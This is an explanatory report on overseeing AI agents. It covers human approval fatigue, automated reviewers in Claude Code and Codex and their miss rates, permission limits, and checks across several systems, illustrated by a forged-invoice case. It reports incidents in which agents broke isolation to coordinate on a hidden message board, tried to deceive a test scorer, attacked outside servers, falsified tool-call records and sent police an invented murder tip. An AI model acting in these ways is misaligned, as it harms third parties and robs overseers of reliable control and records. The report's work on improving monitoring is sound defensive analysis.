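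Mitchell and colleagues also recommend regular breaks, rotating reviewers between tasks, having them do some of the work without AI, and planting known errors to see whether they catch them. They do not test these proposals. The result on visible failures gives some reason to think that planted errors could keep reviewers alert, if they come often enough. Dissanayake and colleagues also showed participants their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects participants fixed rose from 28% to 51%. Practice could explain some or all of this improvement.

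A company can also plant errors to measure how well its own reviewers perform. The finance department could occasionally insert a fake change of bank details, block any resulting payment, and count how many people approve the change. Mitchell and colleagues caution that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that managers might use the results to judge employees. A company that wants honest results should probably use them to change the prompts or the workload before it blames the reviewers.

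A forcing question at step 6 could be about something that isn't on the invoice, such as "Who at the supplier confirmed the new account, and which phone number did you call?" An employee could make up an answer, but would find it hard to answer truthfully without making the call. None of these experiments tested such a question on payments.

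## Automated reviewers and what they leave to people

Human reviewers might have time for such questions if far fewer requests reached them. With an automated reviewer, most actions go ahead without human review, and people see only those that the automated reviewer or a fixed rule refers to them. Anthropic and OpenAI both offer this in their coding agents.

### How auto mode decides

In Claude Code's auto mode, the reviewer is a model that Anthropic calls the classifier. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 gives a fixed order of decisions:

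1. The harness compares the action with rules that the user or the organisation has written. A deny rule blocks it, an allow rule lets it run, and an ask rule produces an approval prompt.
2. If no rule matches, the agent may read files and edit those in its working folder, apart from some protected ones.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the classifier, including most shell commands and network requests.
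4. If the classifier blocks the action, the harness gives the agent the reason, and the agent usually looks for a safer route or asks the user.
5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the harness goes back to asking the user. Auto mode resumes when the user approves an action.

The classifier receives the user's messages and most of the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's own prose or the results of those calls. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the prose might contain a persuasive excuse for a bad action, and that attackers can plant instructions in the results. But without the prose and results, the classifier often can't determine where a value came from.

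In the invoice case, a classifier built this way would receive the request to pay and the step 6 call that writes the new account number. It couldn't compare the old and new numbers, because both reached the agent through tool results. It might still block the change, since it is instructed to treat whatever the agent chooses on its own as unauthorised. It would probably allow the payment at step 8, which the user asked for.

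The classifier first gives a quick yes or no, with instructions to err towards blocking, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the quick stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two stages together blocked 0.4%. But on 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, adding the second stage raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but treated something as consent that didn't cover the action. For example, "clean up the PR" (a pull request) doesn't give permission to overwrite the project's history.

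### What auto mode never approves

Some actions stay blocked whatever the user says. The main one is sending code or secrets to an outside destination, which the user can do only by leaving auto mode or running the command personally. Organisations can add their own "hard deny" rules.

Users can lift other default blocks by giving explicit consent. These blocks cover deployments to production (the live systems that customers use), forced pushes, and merges of pull requests that no person has approved. The user has to name both the action and the detail that makes it dangerous, so "you can force-push" isn't enough without the branch name.

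Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* also lists actions that Claude Code doesn't approve automatically in any mode. They include anything that matches an ask rule, calls to outside tools that the organisation requires approval for, and deletion of critical folders such as the user's home folder.

Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working instead of stopping to ask clarifying questions, so users who switch to it give up some of those pauses along with the approval prompts.

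### Auto-review in Codex

Codex confines the agent to a sandbox, where it can work without review. In OpenAI's *Auto-review*, a second Codex agent takes the user's place in judging requests to do something outside the sandbox, such as contacting a blocked website. OpenAI calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant" because the sandbox stays the same.

*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) illustrates the effect with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. The agent took 9,280 within the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and refused seven. After four of the refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, people would have faced 720 prompts instead of three.

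Unlike Anthropic's classifier, OpenAI's reviewer receives tool results and can look up missing facts. In the invoice case, it could compare the two account numbers, but it would also read any note from the forger claiming that the supplier had changed banks. It therefore has more evidence to judge from than Anthropic's classifier, but is more exposed to text that an attacker has written.

Codex ends the agent's turn after three refusals in a row, or ten in the last 50 reviews. Users can approve a single retry of a refused action, but the reviewer checks it again and may still refuse.

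### Harm in real sessions

In May and June 2026, Anthropic collected real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, to compare auto mode with manual approval. The sessions came from accounts that had agreed to this use of their data. A model rated the harm in each session from 0 to 10, where 7 meant damage on the scale of deleting rows from a production database, and separately rated how explicitly the user had asked for the harmful action. Harm rated 7 or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with auto mode. The rate was also lower with auto mode at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

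Flagged sessions are not a random sample, so these percentages aren't rates for ordinary use. Anthropic doesn't report what share of sessions its systems flagged in each mode, and a difference between those shares could reverse the comparison. For example, if they flagged 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions, serious harm would have occurred in at least 63 of every 100,000 manual sessions and 72 of every 100,000 auto mode sessions.

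The people and tasks may have differed too. Auto mode was still optional at the time, and Anthropic recommends manual approval for sensitive work, where a mistake is more likely to be serious. The comparison is therefore weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, in which testers refused 13.6% of them and the classifier blocked 89%. It still suggests that auto mode did not cause a large increase in serious harm.

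### How much automated reviewers miss

The highest published miss rate comes from an independent test. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote 128 requests that made the user's aim clear but not the permitted scope. The requests covered four kinds of task, such as deleting old branches or cancelling jobs, and varied in how precisely they named the target, how much the action could affect and how risky the setting was. The agent made 253 changes, and auto mode let through 81.0% of those that went beyond the user's authority.

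More than a third of the 253 changes were file edits within the project, which the classifier never received. Agents often edited a file directly when the command they expected to use wasn't available. Of the 160 actions it did receive, the classifier missed 70.3% of the unauthorised ones and blocked 31.9% of the authorised ones.

Ji and colleagues tested an early version of auto mode in a paper dated April 2026. Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports that the agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6. That was one of two models auto mode supported when Anthropic announced it as a research preview in *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Anthropic has since changed the classifier's default model and added many rules, so the current miss rate could be quite different. But the classifier still doesn't review ordinary edits in the working folder.

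Miss rates also depend heavily on the test:

| Reviewer | Actions it should have blocked | Share it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Auto mode, early version | Unauthorised changes after ambiguous requests | 81% |
| Auto mode, early version | 52 real cases of Claude overstepping a request | 17% |
| Auto mode, August 2026 | Clearly dangerous commands from the tester experiment | 11% |
| Auto mode, after changes in 2026 | Artificial attacks by an outside company | 7% |
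| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial cases of an agent overstepping a request | 9.7% |
| Auto-review, April 2026 | Artificial attacks using planted instructions | 0.7% |

Ji and colleagues say their 81% miss rate doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, because they deliberately chose requests with unclear limits. An organisation whose staff give vague instructions should expect more misses than one whose staff say exactly what an agent may change.

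The 7% comes from Apollo Research, an AI safety company that tested auto mode for Anthropic. The rate was 12% before Anthropic strengthened the classifier. On attacks Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% is not an estimate for ordinary use.

In another commissioned test, all 720 attempts to hijack three Claude models in auto mode through planted instructions failed. This shows little about the reviewer, because only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models even without it. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* (2026) reports that an outside researcher later got past auto mode in most of a small set of trials.

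Some misses happen because a command's text doesn't reveal its effects. *Shall We Approve?* tested auto mode on tasks that hid the harm in a file the command ran, and 62.7% of the runs ended badly. When the researchers replaced the classifier with Caper, their trial-run system, the figure fell to 6.9%. The agent and reviewer models both came from companies other than Anthropic, so the 62.7% may not apply to Anthropic's own agent and reviewer.

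Caper also blocked fewer harmless commands. Among those that looked identical to harmful ones, its reviewer blocked 61.8% without a report of the command's effects and 1.0% with one.

A trial run in a copy of the accounting system could show that step 6 redirects two other payments, but it couldn't test step 8, because nobody can reverse a transfer once it reaches the bank.

### Whether a reviewer shares the agent's blind spots

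A reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Built on Broken Assumptions* (2026) tested this by having ten models review one another's code. Each reviewer judged 1,090 pairs of programs, one wrong and one correct, that the same model had written for the same request. The more lenient reviewers accepted 77% to 95% of the wrong programs. The stricter ones, including GPT-6 Astra, rejected 41% to 58% of the correct programs. Reviewers judged both programs correctly in only 4% to 19% of pairs, depending on the reviewer.

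This is strong evidence against assuming that a model from another company will provide an independent check. But it doesn't prove that the models share blind spots, because they may have lacked the information to tell right from wrong. The study limits its conclusion to reviewers with the information it provided.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, found more benefit when the reviewer could run its own tests. They compared 17 ways of checking the work of seven coding models:

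- Two designs put instructions to verify the work in the initial prompt.
- Three reminded the agent to check its work during the run.
- Eight made the agent recheck its work when it tried to finish.
- Four gave the work to a separate, cheaper model, the critic, which returned its findings for the agent to act on.

Compared with no added checks, the critic designs raised average success on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, by 5.9 to 9.5 percentage points and cost 13% to 25% more. Having the agent recheck its own work raised success by 0.7 to 6.0 points, and the versions that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish cost 60% to 76% more. On a set of software repair tasks, the best critic design and the best recheck raised success by about the same amount (6.6 and 6.2 points), but the critic cost much less.

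One agent wrote a search pattern that missed dates appearing before an internet address. The agent's own tests didn't reveal the error, but the critic found it by testing text with the date first. Reviewers need this kind of independence, which came here from a new test and not necessarily from a different kind of model. The critic belonged to the same model family as two of the seven agents. Those two gained the most on Terminal-Bench but less than average on the software repairs, so sharing a family had no consistent effect.

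Zhang and colleagues measured whether agents completed their tasks, not whether they avoided harm. Their critic also examined finished work, whereas a reviewer of payments has to decide before the money leaves. Still, the two studies together suggest that organisations should give a reviewer its own access to evidence before worrying about which company made it. For the invoice agent, the reviewer could query the purchase-order system directly instead of relying on the sub-agent's report, though this wouldn't help if the order itself were forged.

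### From approving actions to setting limits

If models judge individual actions better than tired people do, people could spend their time deciding what agents may do at all. Someone can consider a rule such as "never change a supplier's bank details" once, without a task waiting, and the harness then applies it to every invoice. OpenAI similarly recommends adjusting the sandbox's limits when too many routine actions need review, before teaching the reviewer to approve more.

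Telling agents what they are allowed to do also affects what they attempt. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) tested agents on harmless tasks, with and without a statement of what was allowed. Claude Code went beyond its task in none of the runs with the statement and in 17.1% of the matching runs without it. The tasks involved no attacker, so the result supports giving clear instructions but doesn't show that instructions alone are enough.

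Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI security, agrees that automated review is better than constant approval prompts, but he objects that auto mode still lets through 11% of the dangerous commands. He also doubts that any version could stop an ordinary-looking software package with harmful code inside, and he wants more independent tests. OpenAI likewise says that Auto-review does not guarantee security.

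The objection is right that an automated reviewer can't guarantee safety. If an agent attempts ten dangerous actions and the reviewer independently misses 11% of them, there is a 69% chance that at least one gets through. People offer no guarantee either, and they missed far more of the same commands, so this isn't a reason to return to approving everything by hand. Firm limits make sense wherever a single miss would be unacceptable. Willison similarly wants to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. For the invoice agent, that means removing its permission to edit bank details.

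A harder objection is that people set loose limits too. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written at least one rule allowing shell commands. It also reports that 5% allowed any command at all, and another 43% had rules nearly as broad, such as allowing every Python program. These last two figures may be shares of all active users or only of those with rules. If they cover only those with rules, about 24% of active users had one of these broad rules. OpenAI also found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff allowed every command beginning with "python".

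People don't necessarily check more carefully when they set looser limits. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, developers who gave agents more autonomy also approved more actions without close review. Even among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look.

Software can correct some loose limits. Auto mode suspends the broadest allow rules, though Anthropic says its list of these rules will never be complete. Narrow rules stay in force and can still let through a harmful variant of a permitted command, unless the organisation turns on a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier. Administrators can also set deny rules that individual users can't override.

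Many people probably write broad rules to avoid the prompts, so fewer prompts should mean fewer such rules. But the figures are a good reason not to let each user set limits in the middle of a task. In Yan's experiment, people who set their own rules beforehand blocked fewer unwanted actions than people who answered every prompt. A finance department would do better to have someone who understands payment fraud write the limits and a second person approve any changes.

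### Checkpoints that stay with people

Anthropic made auto mode the default but still recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. In an earlier engineering article, it said auto mode is arguably a step backwards for anyone who actually checks every action carefully.

Some of Anthropic's customers keep human review for similar actions. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes an engineer at the software company Gusto who checks each tool call when Claude works on production systems. An engineer at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, reads Claude's reviews of colleagues' code before they go out. A manager at Garner Health has barred auto mode from approving e-mails and Slack messages. Anthropic chose these customers to feature, so their habits may not be typical, but it is sensible to have a person check actions that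 are hard to reverse.

People should also review finished drafts, such as pull requests, and decide what happens when the automated reviewer repeatedly blocks an agent. A prompt that appears after three blocks deserves more attention than a routine one, so it should show what the agent tried and why the reviewer blocked it.

Actions in the last group depend on a fact that neither the agent nor the reviewer has. In the invoice case, that fact is whether the supplier really changed banks. An automated reviewer can handle the searches, lookups and drafts, but the change at step 6 still needs an ask rule and a person who will phone the supplier.

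The ask rule should cover every way of changing the stored account number. Anthropic warns that a rule for commands beginning with "git push" misses the same push written in another form.

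## Tasks that run across many systems and agents

An ask rule in the harness can cover every way the agent can edit the supplier record, but it doesn't apply at the bank or to another company's agents. The invoice agent works across the mail server, the purchase-order system, the accounting system and the bank, each with its own logins, records and rules for undoing a change. This makes it harder to decide where a person should check the work and to make sure their decision applies everywhere.

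### What each system records

| System | What its own record contains | What its owner can't tell from the record | Whether an employee can undo the step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mail server | A message from outside, and later a confirmation to the sender | That the attachment supplied a new account number | No, once a message has gone |
| Purchase-order system | A login that opened one order | Whether anyone compared the account numbers | Nothing to undo |
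| Accounting system | A new account number and a draft payment, both under the employee's login | Where the number came from | Yes, until the next payment |
| Bank | A valid order from the company | That the account number was only seconds old | Only by asking for the money back |

An investigator with all four records could work out the theft quickly, but each owner normally has only one.

The harness log comes closest to a full record because it contains the agent's calls to every system. But it misses later events inside those systems and covers only one harness. If another company's agent checks the purchase order, the log contains the question and the answer but none of the steps in between. Open protocols make such exchanges easy. The Model Context Protocol connects models to tools, and Agent2Agent lets agents hand tasks to other agents whose workings they can't inspect. Zhu and Cai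 conclude that both protocols improve interoperability but don't establish that the delegation is trustworthy.

### Logins, approvals and undo

Shi and DiFranzo point out that someone can authorise an agent to work in one application while single sign-on (one login for many systems) and stored sessions give it access to several others. An instruction to "update the project" doesn't authorise the agent to edit a colleague's record or submit a form in another role, although the login may allow both. In the invoice case, the employee asked for one payment, but an agent working under that employee's login can also edit the bank details of every supplier the employee deals with.

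An approval in one system doesn't bind another. Suppose a manager approves the draft at step 7 in the accounting system. The bank receives only an order under the company's credentials, and it would accept that order without the approval or with a different amount. Binding approvals solve this only if there is no other route to the bank. The bank may ask for its own confirmation, such as a code from the employee's phone, but the code doesn't show that anyone checked how the account number got on file. With two approvals, each approver may also assume that the other one checked.

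Undoing a workflow can cause new damage if only some of the systems can be restored. Suppose the company discovers the forgery in the evening and restores the accounting system from that morning's backup. This brings back the old account number but erases the day's payments from the records, although the bank has already made them. Every genuine invoice the agents paid that day now looks unpaid, so they may pay it again. To avoid this, the company has to repair just the altered record, which requires knowing exactly what the agent changed.

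### Several agents at once

An earlier section suggested a rule against paying an account that changed during the same run. That rule fails if one agent handles suppliers' letters and another pays invoices. The first changes the account number on Monday and the second pays on Tuesday, so neither run contains both steps. A rule based on the record's history would still work, such as requiring a phone call before any payment to an account that changed in the last 30 days. The accounting system has to enforce it, because neither agent's harness has the history.

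Spending limits have a similar weakness. If five agents may each spend €10,000 without approval, together they may spend €50,000, and whoever set the limit may have assumed the company could lose at most €10,000. Somebody has to track the agents' combined spending. The company also can't count on one agent to notice another's mistake. Zhu and Cai warn of correlated failure in groups of agents, and ten agents that run on the same model may well all accept the same forgery.

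Interrupting the main agent may leave a sub-agent running with credentials that still work, so an interrupt should stop both and cancel their access. The handover between them is also a good place for a check. At step 5, the sub-agent returned only "order matches". If the harness had required it to return the supplier's name, the amount and the account number from the order, a fixed rule could have compared that account number with the one the agent tried to write at step 6.

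### Checks that follow the meaning of an action

Shi and DiFranzo argue that checkpoints should depend on the meaning of an action rather than on events in the interface. Their example, an agent working in a company's web applications, is assembled from published benchmarks and agent systems and doesn't report an actual incident.

Changing a supplier's bank details in a browser might take a dozen clicks. If a harness required approval for each one, eleven of the twelve requests would only be for opening a page or filling in a field. The last click, on "Save", changes where the company's money goes, but a harness that reads only the page may not be able to detect this. Shi and DiFranzo note that a browser can identify a button labelled "submit" without any information that pressing it starts a formal procedure or changes who can see a record. On another page, a button with the same label may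 only run a search.

They would place the checkpoint immediately before a submission that is hard to reverse. It should show the proposed change, the records it affects, the policy that allows it and what remains uncertain. A screenshot may not be enough. At step 6 it would show the new account number but not the two pending payments that the change redirects. The page can also be out of date or contain an attacker's text, so an independent checker may have to query the accounting system directly.

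It is hard to work out what a click means. The people who run an application could label its consequential actions. A company could also close the browser route and let agents act only through structured calls, which name an operation and its arguments. A call to "change supplier account" is much easier to interpret than a click at a certain point on the screen. Zhu and Cai note that the service receiving a structured call can also authenticate the caller, validate the request and record it. However, many applications have no structured route. Shi and DiFranzo also did not test whether checks based on meaning catch more errors than other checks.

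### Whether separate checks are enough

If every system had its own good check, a company might hope to do without a check on the whole task. Four independent checks that each miss 30% of thefts would together miss only about 0.8% (0.3^4 = 0.0081).

In the invoice case the checks aren't independent. The mail filter accepts the message because it contains no malicious software and resembles a known supplier's. The purchase-order system confirms that the reader has access. The accounting system accepts a well-formed account number from a login with permission to edit it, and the bank accepts a valid order within the company's limit. Every check works as intended, and the money still goes to a thief. None of the four systems has the information needed to detect the theft, so a fifth check of the same kind would add almost no protection.

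Separate checks could stop this theft if the one in the accounting system were stronger. Requiring a phone call before any change of bank details would be enough on its own, which is a good reason to strengthen that check first. This works because the theft depends on one unusual step that is worth a call.

A sequence of steps can cause harm even when each step looks routine. Suppose an agent that pays invoices reads an e-mail about a secret merger while looking for an invoice, and later mentions the merger in its confirmation to the supplier. A rule against reading mail or writing to suppliers would stop the agent from doing its ordinary work, and a person who approves the outgoing message may not know that the merger is secret. To recognise the leak, a check has to connect what the agent read in one place with what it is about to send to another.

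### Agents on an unsanctioned message board

In July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, intending to keep them isolated from one another. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate through a shared internal service for installing software packages. One agent started the main message board on the evening of 8 July. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined an attack on Hugging Face. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test, and the attack grew out of their search for ways to deceive the test's automatic scorer.

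Agents could post messages using only the permissions they needed to install packages, so checking each request against those permissions would have found nothing wrong. Together, however, the messages let hundreds of agents organise. In the later stages, the agents broke into another company's servers, which is harmful in itself, and acknowledged in their written reasoning that this was outside their task, so a monitor reading a single agent's reasoning could have caught it. Only the first stage is therefore strong evidence against relying on separate checks, although stopping the agents then would also have prevented the most damage.

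Work also passed from agent to agent with no person in between. METR estimates that one coordinating agent sent about 10% of all assignments on the board while it was active. Of 30 agents that METR sampled at random, nine had received work that originated with this coordinator. An overseer reading one of those nine agents' records would find an instruction from another agent, with no simple way to trace it to its source. The agents' names were little help because the agents chose them, and METR's investigators at first mistook part of the coordinator's name for a project phase.

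METR had the messages and about 1,300 transcripts with the agents' raw reasoning, but the transcripts were so long that the investigators had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable. A small fraction of the activity was missing, and at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained falsified tool calls, in which the recorded command was not the one that had run. The falsifications METR found were small tests, though it could not rule out others. An auditor can rely on a harness log only if the agent cannot access the software that produces it.

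It is less clear when OpenAI's overseers noticed. OpenAI has said that agents used unsanctioned message boards in training from May, and that a model first gained administrator access to the package service on 26 June. Agents got into Hugging Face's servers on 11 July, and Hugging Face reports that it cut off their access on 13 July. METR's investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or its response, so it can't explain why the activity went on for so long. One missing check was for any communication between agents that were meant to be isolated. Whoever ran the package service could have done this without judging what the messages meant, since a single message was already a sign that the isolation had failed.

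How agents behave in a hacking test with impossible tasks is a poor guide to how an invoice agent will behave. But Infosecurity Magazine (2026) reports a similar incident during an ordinary web research task. An outside group, the Nightingale Collective, found about 18,000 posts on a little-known German wiki that agents had used as a message board. OpenAI confirmed the incident.

### A false tip to the police

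On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police an invented tip about a real unsolved murder. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups this with other cases in which a model submitted a sensitive form on a real website. The report's other categories include running commands on outside servers and accessing data behind a paywall. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic describes the real-world impact as minimal.

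Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that a Claude model was told to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. The instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but "did not rule out form submissions". One page described a killing and had a form for witnesses. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description, although the site gave none.

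A list of forbidden clicks could not have handled this well, because submitting a form is harmless in a library catalogue but serious on a page where the police collect evidence. The list was also only an instruction, which the model had to interpret and follow. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) describes a separate case in which a model submitted forms to a government website instead of stopping first. If the harness had paused before every submission to an outside site, a person could have read both forms before they were sent. Testing on copies of websites would have removed the danger without a reviewer.

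Anthropic and the Philadelphia police each had a record of the tip, but for weeks neither knew about it. Anthropic had the test log. Fortune reports that the police had an entry in the website's tip records, which was marked as spam and never forwarded. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) dates Anthropic's discovery to 28 September, 72 days after the tip. CBS News' *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic notified the police on 7 October, nine days later. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip unacceptable.

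The order in which Anthropic searched its logs probably explains much of the delay. *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* (Rijo, 2026) reports that most of the cases came from a review that began in July with cybersecurity tests, where the models should have had no internet access. Anthropic later extended the review to tests with deliberate access, and looked for severe incidents before milder ones. This order was sensible, but it left the tip unread in a log that had existed since the day of the test. The report gives neither the number of incidents nor the number of transcripts reviewed, so readers cannot calculate how common such actions are.

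Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. A scan of about 141,000 transcripts found three but missed the fourth, from January, which Anthropic found only in August while assembling transcripts for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, sent 9.2 million of them to a second stage of review, and found no other case as severe.

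All four cases came from tests that the same outside partner had built. The models' instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. A connection test before each run would have exposed the mistake, if one of the two companies had been responsible for running it.

Only a police check limited the effect of the false tip. It marked the tip as spam, which kept it from investigators, though this may have been luck. Anthropic has since switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring is reliable. Rijo reports that the company's new tool blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging, but it is little evidence of how the tool would handle cases that nobody has found yet.

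### Identifiers and limited permissions

A shared action identifier would save investigators from piecing separate records together by hand. In the invoice case, the harness would create the identifier when the employee asks for the payment and attach it to every call, and each system would store it with its own entry. An auditor starting from the payment could then search for the identifier and find the changed account number and the e-mail that supplied it. The identifier would also help the real supplier. Shi and DiFranzo observe that without notice and an identifier, affected people can't even locate the process they want to challenge. They suggest a limited view of the same record for each audience, so the supplier could learn what changed and whom to contact without seeing the rest of the company's log.

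Runtime tracing already links operations in this way within systems that a company has set up for it. Carrying one identifier through several companies' systems is still largely a proposal, because each company has to accept and keep it. A payment order usually has a reference field that could hold an identifier, but most web forms have no place for one. The identifier also covers only one task. If one agent changes an account number on Monday and another pays into that account on Tuesday, the accounting system has to store Monday's identifier with the account number so that Tuesday's reviewer can find it. An identifier can't stop an action, but a checkpoint can use it to collect the relevant entries.

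Agent identifiers record who acted. If the agent uses the employee's login, the accounting system attributes step 6 to the employee. If the invoice agent has a separate account, the entry could name both the agent and the employee it was working for. The sub-agent could also have its own account. The harness should assign these names, because names that agents choose are easy to confuse, as METR's investigators found. Separate accounts for software are common within companies, but identifiers that any outside website could verify are at a much earlier stage. If such identifiers had existed and the test had used them, the police could have recognised that the tip came from a machine.

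Delegated permissions can prevent harm as well as explain it. Shi and DiFranzo cite work by South and colleagues (2025) that treats delegated authority as limited in scope, auditable and revocable, instead of inferring it from the user's broad intention. For the invoice, the harness might issue a 15-minute permission to read this e-mail, look up this supplier and draft one payment of up to €9,000 to the account on file when the task began. The sub-agent would receive only the part it needs, permission to read one purchase order. Step 6 and any payment to a new account would then fail. Revoking the main agent's permission would also end the sub-agent's.

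Access tokens with a limited scope and an expiry time are already widespread, but their scopes usually cover a kind of access, such as editing supplier records, rather than a single task. Zhu and Cai still list capability-based permissions, which grant specific powers instead of everything an account can do, as a research topic. Short time limits also cause problems when reviewers are slow. If a manager takes two hours to approve the payment, the 15-minute permission will have expired, and the harness will have to get a new one and recheck the facts.

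### Who runs the checks

A check is often most useful where data or authority passes from one system to another. At step 6, an account number from an outside e-mail enters the company's supplier record. From then on, every agent and employee will rely on what was only a stranger's claim.

Luo and Leon-Garcia propose building such checks into the application itself. They represent the application as a graph whose nodes are agents, tools, data sources and human checkpoints, and specify in advance which interactions are allowed. A layer between the nodes, called the agent mesh, enforces these rules and produces audit records. An orchestrator coordinates tasks and controls changes to the graph. A company could put a human checkpoint between incoming mail and the supplier records while still letting the agent copy an amount from the same mail into a draft. It could also restrict messages between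 agents to approved connections. The design exists as a prototype and doesn't cover events inside the bank.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a boundary check that the company already uses in its own tests. A classifier looks for models trying to escape a test environment or unexpectedly gaining internet access. It blocks the action before the tool call runs, ends the task and alerts a person. A classifier with only this purpose would probably not have flagged the police tip, because the model was supposed to have internet access. In that case, the important boundary was between reading a public page and submitting something to the page's owner.

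The owner of an affected system can also check what arrives. Many banks compare the payee's name with the name on the account before they send money, which might expose the forgery at step 8 if the thief's account is in another name. Owners' checks are the most established of these remedies because companies have long needed them against human fraud. They apply to every agent and employee, whatever harness the sender uses. But the owner doesn't know what the user asked for. The bank can't tell that the employee wanted to pay a long-standing supplier at its usual account, so the company still needs its own check that uses both the request and the account number's history.

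Somebody also has to be responsible for the whole chain. Shi and DiFranzo ask for clear ownership of corrections across applications, and Zhu and Cai include accountability across agents in their research agenda. Responsibility between companies is mostly unsettled, but a company can already assign it internally. It could name one person, perhaps the head of accounts payable, who receives the alerts from all four systems, can revoke the agent's access to each, and must inform anyone affected. If the forged payment went through, this person would call the bank first, because the chance of recovering the money shrinks quickly. They would then hold the two redirected payments, restore the old account number and tell the real supplier. Before letting an agent submit payments, the company should arrange a contact at the bank who can act the same day.
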